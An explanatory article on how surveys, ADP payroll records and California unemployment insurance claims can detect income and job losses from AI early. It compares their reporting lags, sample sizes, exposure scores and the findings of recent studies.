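# Detecting income losses from AI early through payment records

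## What labor surveys show about lost income, and when

Governments find out about lost work mostly through surveys. In the United States, the Census Bureau interviews a sample of households every month, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects numbers from a sample of employers. These surveys produce the unemployment rate and the monthly count of jobs. Information about income also appears in payrolls, benefit claims, freelance marketplace payouts, royalty statements, and the tax returns that nearly everyone files. These are *administrative payment data*, records of money paid or owed that exist because someone had to pay, tax or insure it.

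Economists have taken a new interest in payment records because they worry about *displacement*, the loss of jobs, hours, commissions or income because AI does work that people used to do for pay. Payment records might show displacement sooner than labor surveys do, and how much sooner depends in part on how good the surveys are.

Suppose a freelance illustrator earns $60,000 a year from magazine and book commissions. On July 1 she loses half of them because two regular clients have started generating their pictures with software. She still works on the remaining commissions every week. Which official figure would change?

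### Four surveys and one illustrator

The unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), or household survey. Interviewers try to reach about 60,000 eligible households a month and interview each one eight times over 16 months, according to BLS's *CPS Response Rates*. They ask what each household member did in one week, usually the one that includes the 12th of the month.

Under BLS's *Employment Situation Technical Note*, a person is employed if she did any work at all as a paid employee in that week, or worked in her own business. The illustrator is therefore counted as employed both in June, with a full order book, and in September, with half of one. If she had lost every commission, she would count as unemployed only if she was available for work and had actively looked for it in the past four weeks. Interviewers do ask about hours, so she might be reclassified from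 full-time to part-time, but that is about the only way her loss could show up in the monthly figures.

The illustrator's pay is even harder to find. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026), a review for the think tank Washington Center for Equitable Growth, notes that BLS publishes CPS earnings only once a quarter, from a subset of the sample, and that the figures rely on what people report. The standard weekly earnings series also covers only wage and salary workers. The illustrator may not be the one answering the survey, because one member generally responds for the whole household, according to the Census Bureau. Her husband may know that she is still drawing without knowing how much she has invoiced.

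*Federal Statistics* (2026), an audit of the monthly jobs report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites three studies which found that the household questionnaire mismeasures freelance and gig work, partly because people who do only a few hours a week do not always mention it. The effect on total employment may be small, but even an accurate total would not show the illustrator's lost income, because the interviewers have recorded the illustrator's work status correctly.

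Every other January, the interviewers also ask about job loss. In BLS's *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026), "long-tenured displaced workers" are wage and salary workers who had held a job for at least three years and lost it because the workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position. This definition excludes freelancers, even those who have worked for the same magazine for years.

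The second half of the monthly jobs report comes from the employer payroll survey, officially the Current Employment Statistics survey. Each month, BLS collects data from the payroll records of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, which together hold roughly 26 percent of nonfarm payroll jobs, and estimates jobs, hours and earnings by industry. The survey excludes the self-employed, so it never included the illustrator's commissions. It also counts jobs, while the CPS counts people. If she already teaches drawing part-time at a college and takes a second part-time job in a shop to make up for the lost commissions, the CPS still counts her as one employed person, but the payroll survey records a job gain.

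The jobs report is not much use for tracking a narrow occupation. Its payroll survey doesn't record occupations, and Beech notes that the monthly household release is difficult to narrow to a group such as computer programmers. Researchers instead use the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, an annual survey in which employers report how many people they have in each occupation and what they pay them. Results take about six months to appear. This is the best of the four sources for tracking staff illustrators at a publishing house, but it excludes independent contractors, so a publisher's staffing figures don't change if it stops buying freelance work.

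That leaves the American Community Survey, in which the Census Bureau asks households for their total income over the previous 12 months. The illustrator's loss can show up here in dollars, but its size depends on when she fills in the form. At the start of September, she reports ten months at $5,000 and two at $2,500, or $55,000, which is 8 percent below her usual $60,000. At the end of December, she reports $45,000, which is 25 percent below, although her monthly commissions have fallen by half in both cases. The Bureau releases results once a year, and as Beech says, a 12-month total cannot capture a trend within the year. An annual supplement to the CPS also covers income sources in more detail.

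### When the figures appear

The *reporting lag* of a source is the time between a change in income and the date when analysts can study a record of it. The two monthly surveys have short lags. BLS normally publishes their results on the first Friday of the month, roughly three weeks after the period they cover. The lag for an individual worker is a bit longer, because the surveys ask about only one week or one pay period. If someone loses her work on the 20th, after that month's reference week, her loss can first appear in the next month's interviews. BLS publishes those results early in the following month, about six weeks after she lost the work.

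*Lead time* is how much earlier one source shows a change than another does. If marketplace payout records had shown the illustrator's trade shrinking two weeks after the event, their lead time over the household survey would be about four weeks, assuming the survey showed the change at all.

The first job figures are also provisional. Later estimates add employers who answer late. In 2024, the first release was based on about 60 percent of the survey's coverage and the third on about 90 percent. Once a year, BLS also adjusts the series to match counts from employers' unemployment insurance filings, which cover about 97 percent of employment. GAO traced the estimate for July 2023 through these revisions. It began as a gain of 187,000 jobs, then became 157,000, then 236,000. The first annual correction changed it to 184,000 and the second to 148,000, in February 2025, a year and a half after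 the first announcement.

The latest jobs report shows how uncertain a first estimate can be. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that on 4 December 2026 BLS announced a loss of 6,000 jobs for November, where economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and revised September and October down by a total of 78,000 jobs. BLS puts the 90 percent confidence interval for a monthly change at about plus or minus 122,000, so the true figure for November could plausibly be between a loss of 128,000 and a gain of 116,000.

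### Fourteen respondents

That margin is tolerable for a country with well over 150 million jobs. Displacement by AI is likely to be uneven across occupations, however, and at that level the household sample thins out quickly. The CPS had the same number of households in 2026 as in 1981, while the population has grown by 61 percent. BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) estimates that a single respondent now stands for about 3,500 people, against about 2,100 twenty years ago. An occupation with 50,000 members therefore gets

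$$\frac{50{,}000}{3{,}500} \approx 14$$

respondents in the whole country. And 14 is only the average. Chance alone will often put 10 members of the occupation in one month's sample and 18 in another's, with no change in the occupation itself.

Users of the survey can work out the error more formally. The Census Bureau's *Source of the Data and Accuracy of the Estimates* gives an approximate standard error for an estimated number of people $x$:

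$$s = \sqrt{ax^2 + bx}$$

The August 2022 edition lists the parameters for employed people as $a = -0.000013$ and $b = 2{,}481$. With $x = 50{,}000$, the first term is negligible and $s$ is about 11,100. The 90 percent interval that the federal agencies use extends $1.645s$ on either side of $x$, from roughly 32,000 to 68,000. About 74 percent of households took part that month. Fewer do now, so the present error is probably larger.

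An early warning depends on detecting changes, which surveys measure less precisely than single-month levels because both estimates have sampling error. Samples taken 17 months apart share no households, so the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. Employment in the occupation would have to fall by about 23,000, or nearly half, to be statistically significant at the usual 90 percent level. Months closer together share some households, which narrows the margin somewhat. If one member in ten lost all their work, the sample would include only one or two fewer employed people. If all 50,000 lost half their income but kept working a little every week, as the illustrator did, the employment estimate would not change.

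The usual remedy is to average over more months. According to BLS's *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018), the agency generally publishes a rate only if the group it describes has more than 75,000 people for a monthly figure, 60,000 for a quarterly average or 35,000 for a yearly one. An unemployment rate for an occupation of 50,000 people would therefore appear only as a yearly average. The headline figures have a three-week lag, but for small occupations the household survey is in effect an annual source.

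### Falling response rates and a missing month

Survey response rates have been falling for more than a decade. GAO found that between 2015 and 2025 they fell from 87 to 69 percent for the household survey and from 62 to 42 percent for the payroll survey. The headline unemployment rate has also become less precise. Twenty years ago a monthly change of 0.18 percentage points was statistically significant, but BLS now needs two months of data to detect a change that size with the same confidence. In April 2025 the agency loosened its standard for the smallest change it should be able to detect, from 0.2 to 0.3 points.

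Statisticians can calculate how much precision a survey loses when fewer people respond, but bias is harder to judge because it depends on who stops answering. *More than Missing Data* (Miller and Pitts, 2026), an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, cites earlier research which found that people who reported being unemployed or out of the labor force were more likely to be missing from later interviews. If so, the survey would understate unemployment, making it less useful as an early warning. The studies GAO reviewed found limited bias in the main estimates, but none of them tested for it after 2021, and response rates have kept falling since, so the question looks open.

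Census interviewers did not conduct the October 2025 survey because federal funding lapsed from 1 October to 12 November, and the Census Bureau's *CPS Basic Monthly Footnotes* records that no data file exists for that month. Analysts often compare a month with the same month a year earlier to cancel out seasonal swings, and Miller and Pitts point out that this comparison is impossible for both October 2025 and October 2026.

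The shutdown may also have done some lasting harm to response rates. The rate fell by almost five percentage points between the September and November surveys. The Census Bureau normally sends households a letter before their first interview, but it sent none for November. By February 2026 the overall rate had returned to its earlier declining trend, but Miller and Pitts found that households that joined the sample after the shutdown responded at below-trend rates in 12 of 13 observations. Households that joined before it responded at unusually high rates, which held up the average. The last of these earlier households leave the sample by January 2027. If the newer households keep responding at the same rates, the overall rate will fall once the earlier ones are gone.

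BLS and the Census Bureau plan to let households answer online starting in 2027, though officials told GAO that tight funding may delay the full change. Some of the experts GAO consulted also proposed adding administrative data, such as unemployment insurance records, to the surveys.

### AI exposure scores

Even with higher response rates, the surveys would not show whether workers lost work to AI, because the regular interviews include no question about it. Researchers therefore estimate AI's effect by giving each occupation a score for *AI exposure* and comparing workers in high-scoring occupations with workers in low-scoring ones. This also eases the problem of the 14 respondents, since it pools many small occupations into a few large groups.

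*Potential exposure* is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do. The best-known version comes from Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). They used task descriptions from O\*NET, the Department of Labor's database of occupations. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 judged whether a person with access to a language model could do each task in half the time or less with no loss of quality. A task could pass with the model alone, pass only with extra software built around the model, or fail. One of the paper's summary scores counts a task that needs the extra software as half. An occupation with 20 equally weighted tasks, of which five pass with the model alone and six need the extra software, scores (5 + 3) / 20, or 40 percent.

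Another score of this type, *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), estimates that skills existing AI tools can perform make up 11.7 percent of US wage value, or about $1.2 trillion. Visible adoption, concentrated in computing and technology jobs, accounts for 2.2 percent. Chopra and colleagues state that the index does not predict job losses or the timing of adoption, and compare it to a map of earthquake zones.

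*Observed exposure* is based on how people actually use AI. Since 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has sorted samples of conversations with Claude by the O\*NET task they most resemble. An occupation scores high if many of its tasks turn up in these conversations. This avoids guessing what a model could do, but it doesn't show who is using it. A conversation matched to an illustrator's task may come from an illustrator or from a marketing manager who would once have hired one, and the two cases have opposite implications for the illustrator's income. The scores also cover only one company's product, so they leave out clients who use another firm's image generator.

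The two kinds of score often differ for the same occupation. A research review published by Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that several clerical and office administration jobs rank low on current use but high on potential exposure, and that measures of potential exposure also differ from one another. The choice of score can therefore change a study's result.

Neither kind shows why any particular person lost work. The score is assigned by occupation, so every illustrator in the country has the same one. The data don't distinguish an illustrator whose client switched to an image generator from one whose client went bankrupt. Comparing exposed and unexposed occupations can help show AI's effect, but only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without it. They also differ in other ways, such as how much their employers over-hired during the pandemic and how easily people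 can do the work from home.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) made this comparison with CPS data and found that unemployment had risen *less* in the more exposed occupations. Their broad conclusion held when they switched exposure measures, which answers part of the worry about the choice of score. However, as the Brookings review points out, the CPS has too few respondents to divide narrow age groups by level of exposure, so a loss confined to, say, illustrators in their early twenties could go unnoticed in that average.

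## Payroll records

Every time a firm pays its staff, its payroll software creates a record for each employee. ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States, creates these records for firms that employ more than 26 million people, about one US worker in six. It lets a few economists study an anonymized sample under privacy terms that keep the records themselves confidential.

The best-known result comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study by economists at Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab. They first published it in August 2025, and the August 2026 revision uses data through June 2026.

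### From the pay run to the research file

Suppose a 24-year-old works full-time as a search engine optimization specialist at a marketing agency that uses ADP. The agency's pay run records her employer, job title, year of birth and pay. Her title is one of more than 7,000 standardized job titles at ADP. ADP's research team matches each title to a code in the Standard Occupational Classification, the federal list of occupations, using the job description, industry and location.

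The Stanford researchers then look up the AI exposure score for that code, mainly using the potential exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. ADP's codes follow the 2010 edition of the federal list and the scores follow the 2018 edition, so the researchers also need a conversion table. They rank the occupations by score and divide them into five groups. They count the specialist among the workers aged 22 to 25 in one of these groups, and track how the headcount in each group has changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

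About 30 percent of the sample has no job title. Where possible, the researchers fill the gap with the worker's most recent earlier job code or, failing that, the next later one, and they drop anyone they still cannot match. Among 22 to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment in June 2026 was 8 percent below its November 2022 level with no gaps filled, 7 percent below using only earlier codes, and 12 percent below using both, as in the main results. Using later codes probably makes the decline look larger because the early months have years of later records to draw on and the last month has none, so the method adds workers mostly to the start of the period. The decline appears under all three methods, but its size is uncertain by several points. Anyone using the data for live monitoring should also expect revisions, because the later code that will fill a gap in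 this month's records may not exist yet.

ADP's clients also change. If a firm with 2,000 employees moves to another payroll processor, all 2,000 disappear from the records even though nobody has lost a job. The researchers therefore keep only firms with records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. This *balanced panel* covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They also study trends before ChatGPT using a smaller panel that starts in January 2018.

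Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by 3.7 percent in the full sample and rose by 6.3 percent in the balanced panel, while BLS's count of nonfarm jobs rose by 3.1 percent. The balanced panel grew faster than the country, probably because it leaves out every firm that closed. It is therefore a poor guide to total employment, and the study relies on comparisons between groups of workers within it.

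### The 19 percent shortfall

The study presents six facts about total employment, young workers, the trend over time, hiring, the way people use AI, and pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no evidence of widespread displacement in total employment. Employment grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with about 6 percent in the panel as a whole.

The picture is different for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 1,000 exposed jobs that this age group held in November 2022, there were 890 in June 2026. If exposed jobs had grown as fast as less exposed ones, there would have been 1,100. The shortfall is

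$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

or 19 percent. Of the 210 missing jobs, 110 are an actual decline, and the other 100 are growth that did not happen. Someone who doubts that exposed jobs would have grown by 10 percent without AI can accept the 110 and reject the 100. The measure also depends on what happens in the comparison group. A hiring boom in home health care, which has low exposure, would increase the shortfall even if no young software developer lost a job.

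Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 percent, so a general collapse in these occupations doesn't explain the weaker employment of young workers.

The headline figure has changed with each version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. The August 2025 version reported a 13 percent relative decline, and the November 2025 version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported 16 percent. Both figures came from a statistical model that compares exposure groups within the same firm, so that a firm cutting staff across the board would not count as an AI effect. The latest figure, 19 percent, cannot be compared directly with those two because it is the simple ratio above. That ratio was 15 percent on the July 2025 data, so by this measure the gap widened by four points in eleven months.

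The within-firm result has become less certain. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the August 2025 calculation on the current data, with better occupation codes and the original filters, the decline in the most exposed fifth was less than half its earlier size and no longer statistically significant. The decline in the next most exposed fifth was slightly larger than before. They say they now prefer the simple measure because it needs no modeling choices. That is reasonable, but the simple measure does not remove shocks that hit particular firms.

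Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people use AI in each occupation. Anthropic's usage data classify conversations with Claude as automation, where the user hands over a task, or as complementary use, where the user works on a task with Claude, learns from it or checks work with it. For each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automation score, employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower. Complementary use had no significant relation to their employment, and for workers aged 41 to 49 it was associated with slightly faster growth. The researchers call this their most direct evidence on the mechanism, because a general slowdown in office work would not obviously explain why the losses follow automation so closely.

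The researchers also had an OpenAI model score ADP's job titles on how much each job relies on *codified* knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks, and on *tacit* knowledge, which they pick up through practice. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, but this pattern was not significant once the researchers accounted for the share of college graduates in each occupation.

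A more direct test would check whether the firms that stopped hiring juniors had adopted AI, but ADP hides the firms' identities from the researchers, so they grouped states by Claude use instead. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states with the heaviest use and by much less in the states with the lightest.

The headline employment gap for young workers changes little when the researchers control for interest rates and remote work, but roughly halves when they control for education. Some divergence also predates ChatGPT. Summarizing the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say they cannot yet answer definitively whether AI is the cause.

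### Fewer hires, and the pay the file leaves out

The researchers found none of the extra departures that layoffs would cause, even though headcount fell. They count a hire when a worker appears at a firm where she was absent the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears from a firm. To get the rate for each, they divide the twelve-month total by the headcount at the start. Both rates have fallen since 2022. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, so the difference in headcount comes from hiring.

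Suppose a firm has 100 analysts aged 22 to 25, and each year 40 of them resign or turn 26. If it hires only 30 replacements in that age range, it has 90 young analysts after a year without having dismissed anyone. Because people leave such a narrow age band quickly, a modest cut in hiring soon lowers the headcount.

This kind of loss is hard to observe in other ways. The 10 people the firm did not hire have not lost jobs, so BLS's survey would not count them as displaced workers. They may not appear in payroll data either. The records show fewer young analysts than before, but not who would otherwise have been hired, whether they found other work, or what it pays.

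Pay has changed much less than employment. After adjusting for inflation, the researchers found little difference in base pay trends between more and less exposed occupations. Average pay could mislead here, because when a firm hires fewer juniors, its remaining staff are more senior and better paid. The researchers therefore looked separately at new hires and at people who stayed in the same job. Among those who stayed, base pay rose slightly more slowly in exposed occupations at all ages. Starting pay for young new hires had no clear relation to exposure. One possible explanation for the small change in pay is that employers rarely cut salaries, at least in the short run, and find it easier not to fill a post.

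However, the research file contains only annual *base* pay. It leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions, tips and company shares, which together tend to matter most in the well-paid occupations that are also the most exposed to AI. Suppose a salesperson has a $40,000 salary and usually earns another $30,000 in commissions. If her employer gives half of her customer inquiries to a chatbot and her commissions fall by half, her income drops from $70,000 to $55,000, or 21 percent. The study would find no change, because her base pay and employment status stay the same. This is probably the file's most serious gap for early detection of income losses, as opposed to job losses. It should be possible to close, since employers usually pay commissions and bonuses through payroll too.

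### The same comparison in a national survey

ADP's clients are not a random sample of employers, so the researchers repeated their comparison using data from the American Community Survey (ACS). They compared employment growth among 22 to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations between 2022 and 2024, the latest year available. In the ADP panel, the most exposed group grew 13.2 percentage points less than the least exposed. In the ACS, restricted to full-time employees to match ADP, it grew 1.9 points less. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in growth runs from −5.9 to +2.0 points, so the survey provides no clear evidence of a gap.

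The difference between the two sources varies a great deal by sector:

| Sector | Gap in ADP panel (points) | Gap in ACS (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| Goods-producing industries | −3.7 | +5.7 |
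| All sectors | −13.2 | −1.9 |

The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, which include much of the work that AI can do. The ACS interval for these sectors is wide, from −35.3 to −7.2, but excludes zero. In education, health and public administration, the two sources' estimates have opposite signs.

ADP's panel has too many young workers in the first of these sectors (34 percent, against 22 percent in the ACS) and too few in schools, hospitals and government. But weighting ADP's sector gaps by the ACS's sector shares only shrinks the overall gap from about 13 points to about 11, so most of the disagreement between the two sources lies within sectors.

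Some of the difference between the ACS and ADP figures may come from the survey. The Census Bureau gives each ACS respondent a weight, the number of people that respondent represents, and it revised the population estimates behind these weights for 2024 to improve its count of international migrants. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the change reduced the weights of young people in less exposed occupations more than those of their exposed peers, which would make growth in less exposed jobs look too slow. When they counted respondents without weights, the ACS gap rose from 1.9 to 4.2 points, still less than a third of the ADP figure.

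The payroll data therefore seem to reflect a real change among young white-collar workers, but they overstate its size nationally. The researchers also warn that some workers may simply have moved to firms outside the panel.

### The monthly dashboard

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP now publish the main comparisons every month on the Canaries Dashboard. At launch, the dashboard covered 25,000 firms. In November 2022, those firms employed 4.6 million workers with a known occupation, across more than 730 occupations. The dashboard also uses a balanced panel, but its five-year window moves forward each month.

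Richardson, ADP's chief economist, reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that in July 2026 employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3 percent lower than a year earlier, the 34th month in a row with a year-on-year fall. Their employment in the least exposed jobs was flat. Among 26- to 30-year-olds, employment fell by 2.1 percent in highly exposed jobs and grew by 1.8 percent in the least exposed.

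For June, Richardson reported a 4.3 percent fall for the youngest group in highly exposed jobs. The smaller decline in July is weak evidence of a recovery. A year-on-year rate can ease because employers are hiring again or because the figure from a year earlier was already low, and one month is too short to tell which. For workers of the same age, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports a similar average decline of 3.8 percent a year in AI-exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release, while the least exposed occupations grew by 2 percent a year.

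The dashboard can also split these groups by gender. The same split in the household survey would leave very few respondents per group. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth has shrunk by 4.5 percent a year for women and 2.5 percent for men. But young women also do worse than young men in the least exposed fifth, so the Lab attributes most of the AI-related difference to the kinds of jobs women hold.

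### How much earlier was the warning?

Payroll data can be quick. ADP published its count of private-sector jobs for October 2026 on 4 November (Kazin, 2026, *Private sector added 86,000 jobs in October, above expectations, ADP says*), two days before BLS's usual release date. The breakdown by age and exposure takes longer. ADP released the June dashboard results around 22 July, about three weeks after the month ended, which is no faster than the household survey.

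The advantage of payroll data is their size. In a typical month the CPS includes between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, and between 30 and 63 customer service representatives of that age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the survey's employment estimates for these groups often jump by 20 percent or more from one month to the next. An 11 percent decline over three and a half years is hard to detect when monthly estimates vary that much.

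An 11 percent fall in the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations is too small to affect the national totals. This age group held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the dashboard's sample in November 2022, and 57 percent of the age group in the study's panel worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. The fall therefore comes to about 0.5 percent of all jobs, or some 20,000 in a sample of 4.6 million.

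When the first version of the payroll study appeared in August 2025, Eckhardt and Goldschlag's analysis of the CPS showed unemployment rising less in the more exposed occupations. The two results are compatible, since the payroll panel shows no general loss of exposed jobs either. The more important question is whether surveys have since found the decline among young workers that the payroll study reported.

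The ACS has done so only in part, and slowly. When the researchers published their revision in August 2026, the newest ACS data were for 2024, 18 months behind the payroll panel. Those data showed a clear gap in professional, information and financial services but not overall.

Data from the Current Population Survey (CPS) have not confirmed this so far. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) studied unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates look for work. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young workers without a degree. The result was the same when the paper also counted people who wanted a job but did not meet the official definition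 of unemployment.

This weakens the case for a large effect on young workers, but the two studies measure different things. A graduate who cannot find work as an analyst and becomes a home health aide counts as employed in the CPS. In payroll data she is missing from the exposed group and may appear in the less exposed one. Such moves would widen the payroll gap without raising unemployment, and she could earn less than she would have as an analyst. Neither study follows individual graduates, so this explanation is a guess.

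In the payroll records, employment of young workers in exposed jobs started falling year on year in October 2023, 22 months before the researchers published their study. ADP Research, the company's research arm, had also noticed that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. But anyone who raised an alarm in late 2023 might have blamed the wrong cause. According to the Lab, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024 with the researchers' broadest set of controls, and the earlier declines probably had little to do with AI.

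### Who is missing

Very few firms in the study's panel have fewer than 10 employees. Shops, restaurants and hotels are underrepresented, while manufacturers and wholesalers are overrepresented. Occupations with high AI exposure are also overrepresented, which makes the panel well suited to detecting AI's effects but poorly suited to estimating national totals. The Lab plans to expand and reweight the dashboard's sample.

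A balanced panel excludes new firms until they have enough years of records. This could matter for young workers in particular, because Americans have been applying to start businesses at well above the pre-pandemic rate. If some entry-level jobs have moved to start-ups, they would appear in the panel as losses. The researchers obtained similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but that version would also miss start-ups that do not use ADP.

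The study also leaves part-time and temporary staff out of its main results, though adding them changes little. Freelancers are missing altogether because companies pay them by invoice rather than through payroll. If a magazine dismisses a staff illustrator and buys the same pictures from a freelancer, the payroll data show a lost job but not the increase in the freelancer's income.

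## Unemployment claims and employers' wage reports

A payroll company has records only of its own clients' staff. US states run unemployment insurance, which covers almost all employees and produces two kinds of record. Every quarter, employers report what they paid each employee, because the state taxes those wages to fund the benefits. Workers who lose a job can also file a claim, which reaches analysts within weeks and includes the worker's occupation. Wage reports cover far more people, but they take months to reach researchers and in most states leave out the occupation.

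### One layoff in two records

Suppose the search engine optimization specialist at the marketing agency lives in California, and the agency lays her off on 20 October 2026. A few days later she files an *initial claim*, a first or reopened application for unemployment benefits. She gives her occupation, age, education and county. If she earned enough before the layoff, the state pays her half her former weekly pay, up to $450 a week, for up to 26 weeks.

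California published its October claims by AI exposure on 12 November, 23 days after the layoff. The household survey would first have found her unemployed in its November interviews, and BLS published those results on 4 December, about three weeks after the claims data. If she had waited a month to apply for benefits, the survey results would have come first.

Her employer's record takes much longer. In January 2027 the agency sends the state its wage report for October to December, which gives her total pay for the quarter but not her job title or the reason she left. The Census Bureau uses the states' wage reports to produce the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI), which count jobs, hires, departures and earnings by place, industry, and workers' age, sex and education. According to *Census Bureau Releases 2026 Q3 Quarterly Workforce Indicators Data* (2026), the national figures available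 in September 2026 ended with the third quarter of 2025. State figures ran one quarter later, though the Bureau may delay or skip a state whose data have problems. At that pace, the specialist's layoff will appear in the national figures around the end of 2027.

### How California scores a claim

The California AI-Unemployment Tracker turns unemployment claims into a monthly indicator. The California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, built it with the state's Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment benefits. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and first results.

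The claimant picks an occupation from a drop-down menu. The claims data store it as a three-digit code from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, an older federal list, while AI exposure scores use the newer Standard Occupational Classification. One old code often covers several of the newer occupations. The researchers therefore average the scores of those occupations, giving more weight to the ones that employed more Californians in May 2021. In their technical appendix, Hyman and colleagues work through code 219, "computing and account-recording occupations". These are its four largest clerical occupations:

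| Occupation under code 219 | Potential exposure | Share of the code's employment |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 0.802 | 12.9% |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 0.644 | 13.0% |
| General office clerks | 0.576 | 20.7% |
| Stock clerks and order fillers | 0.182 | 19.7% |
| Average for the whole code | 0.533 | 100% |

Next, the researchers sort the claims into three groups by potential exposure score. Scores of 0.49 or more are high, scores below 0.12 are low, and the rest are in the middle. Anyone who picks code 219 is placed in the high group, including a stock clerk, whose own score of 0.182 belongs in the middle group. If a warehouse chain closed, claims from some of its stock clerks would raise the count of highly exposed claims.

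California EDD's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) acknowledges that nobody checks the occupation a claimant picks. The specialist could reasonably describe her work as marketing, writing or computing, and each choice might give her a different score.

A second version of the tracker uses observed exposure from conversations with Claude. The two exposure scores are only moderately correlated across occupations (0.55).

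The tracker counts each group's claims by month and usually reports a three-month average, which removes some noise but delays a warning. If claims from the highly exposed group jump from 50,000 to 62,000 a month and stay there, the average rises to 54,000 in the first month, 58,000 in the second and 62,000 in the third. A 24 percent jump therefore looks like 8 percent at first.

### No statewide surge

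Hyman and colleagues found that, apart from the pandemic surge, claims from the three exposure groups moved roughly in parallel through May 2026. Highly exposed occupations accounted for 27.8 percent of initial claims in 2017–19 and 30.3 percent in 2023–25, but the researchers found no statistically significant increase in their share.

The monthly updates since then have been uneventful. The latest figures in California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) are for October 2026. After seasonal adjustment, the average number of claims with high potential exposure fell 1.3 percent, from about 50,500 to 49,800, and the average for high observed exposure fell 2 percent, from about 65,800 to 64,500. The Lab considers both changes normal. They are small enough that the choice of method can reverse their direction. In the September update, for example, seasonally adjusted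 claims from highly exposed occupations rose modestly, while the unadjusted average for potential exposure fell 4.4 percent.

Claims did rise in some groups. Among people with a bachelor's degree, claims from highly exposed occupations rose from roughly 13,000 a month when ChatGPT was released in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Part of the 2023 jump was probably seasonal, because claims from exposed occupations also rose in mid-2022. Claims from graduates in less exposed jobs rose by less.

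The appendix compares these two groups of graduates using difference-in-differences. The gap between them was persistently wider after November 2022, but it had already begun to open before then (a *pre-trend*). Hyman and colleagues say this makes it harder to attribute the later gap to ChatGPT.

Comparing the San Francisco Bay Area with the rest of California is cleaner. Claims from highly exposed workers in the Bay Area rose by more than 50 percent after ChatGPT's release and stayed high relative to similar workers elsewhere in the state. The researchers found no troubling difference in trends between the two regions before the release, and they rank this comparison among their strongest evidence. However, California's technology companies are concentrated in the Bay Area, so a technology slump for any other reason, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom, would produce the same gap.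 The average AI exposure of Bay Area claims also began rising several months before ChatGPT existed.

Statewide, claims from exposed jobs also rose sharply in 2023 in two industries that employ many technology workers, information and professional services, and stayed high in professional services. Hyman and colleagues think the initial rise probably reflects the aftermath of the pandemic. They find the persistence into 2026 harder to explain that way, but they do not claim that AI caused it. They give no standard errors for the comparisons because there is only one number per group each month. The claims are a full count, so sampling error is not a concern, but the paper does not measure how far apart two such groups would normally drift without AI.

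### Six layoffs that companies blamed on AI

Hyman and his co-authors also tested whether the tracker can detect layoffs linked to AI. They picked six large employers that had publicly announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025, using company statements and press coverage to exclude cases that looked like ordinary cost-cutting. They took the layoff dates from the notices employers must file before mass layoffs and counted unemployment claims from each employer's former staff.

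Before the layoffs, the six employers together accounted for about 100 claims a week. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs and stayed high in the following weeks. A disproportionate number came from highly exposed occupations. After allowing for normal turnover, about 58 percent of the affected employees filed within ten weeks.

The 58 percent filing rate is good evidence that exposed workers use the unemployment system, even though $450 a week replaces only about 16 percent of a $150,000 salary. It is better evidence than the 30 percent share of all claims, which can't be interpreted without knowing how many people in exposed occupations lost their jobs.

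The test does not show that AI caused the layoffs. It relies on the employers' explanations, and companies may prefer to blame AI rather than poor results. The researchers also did not compare these layoffs with layoffs that had other causes. Most software companies employ many people in highly exposed occupations, so a layoff after a lost contract would probably produce the same spike.

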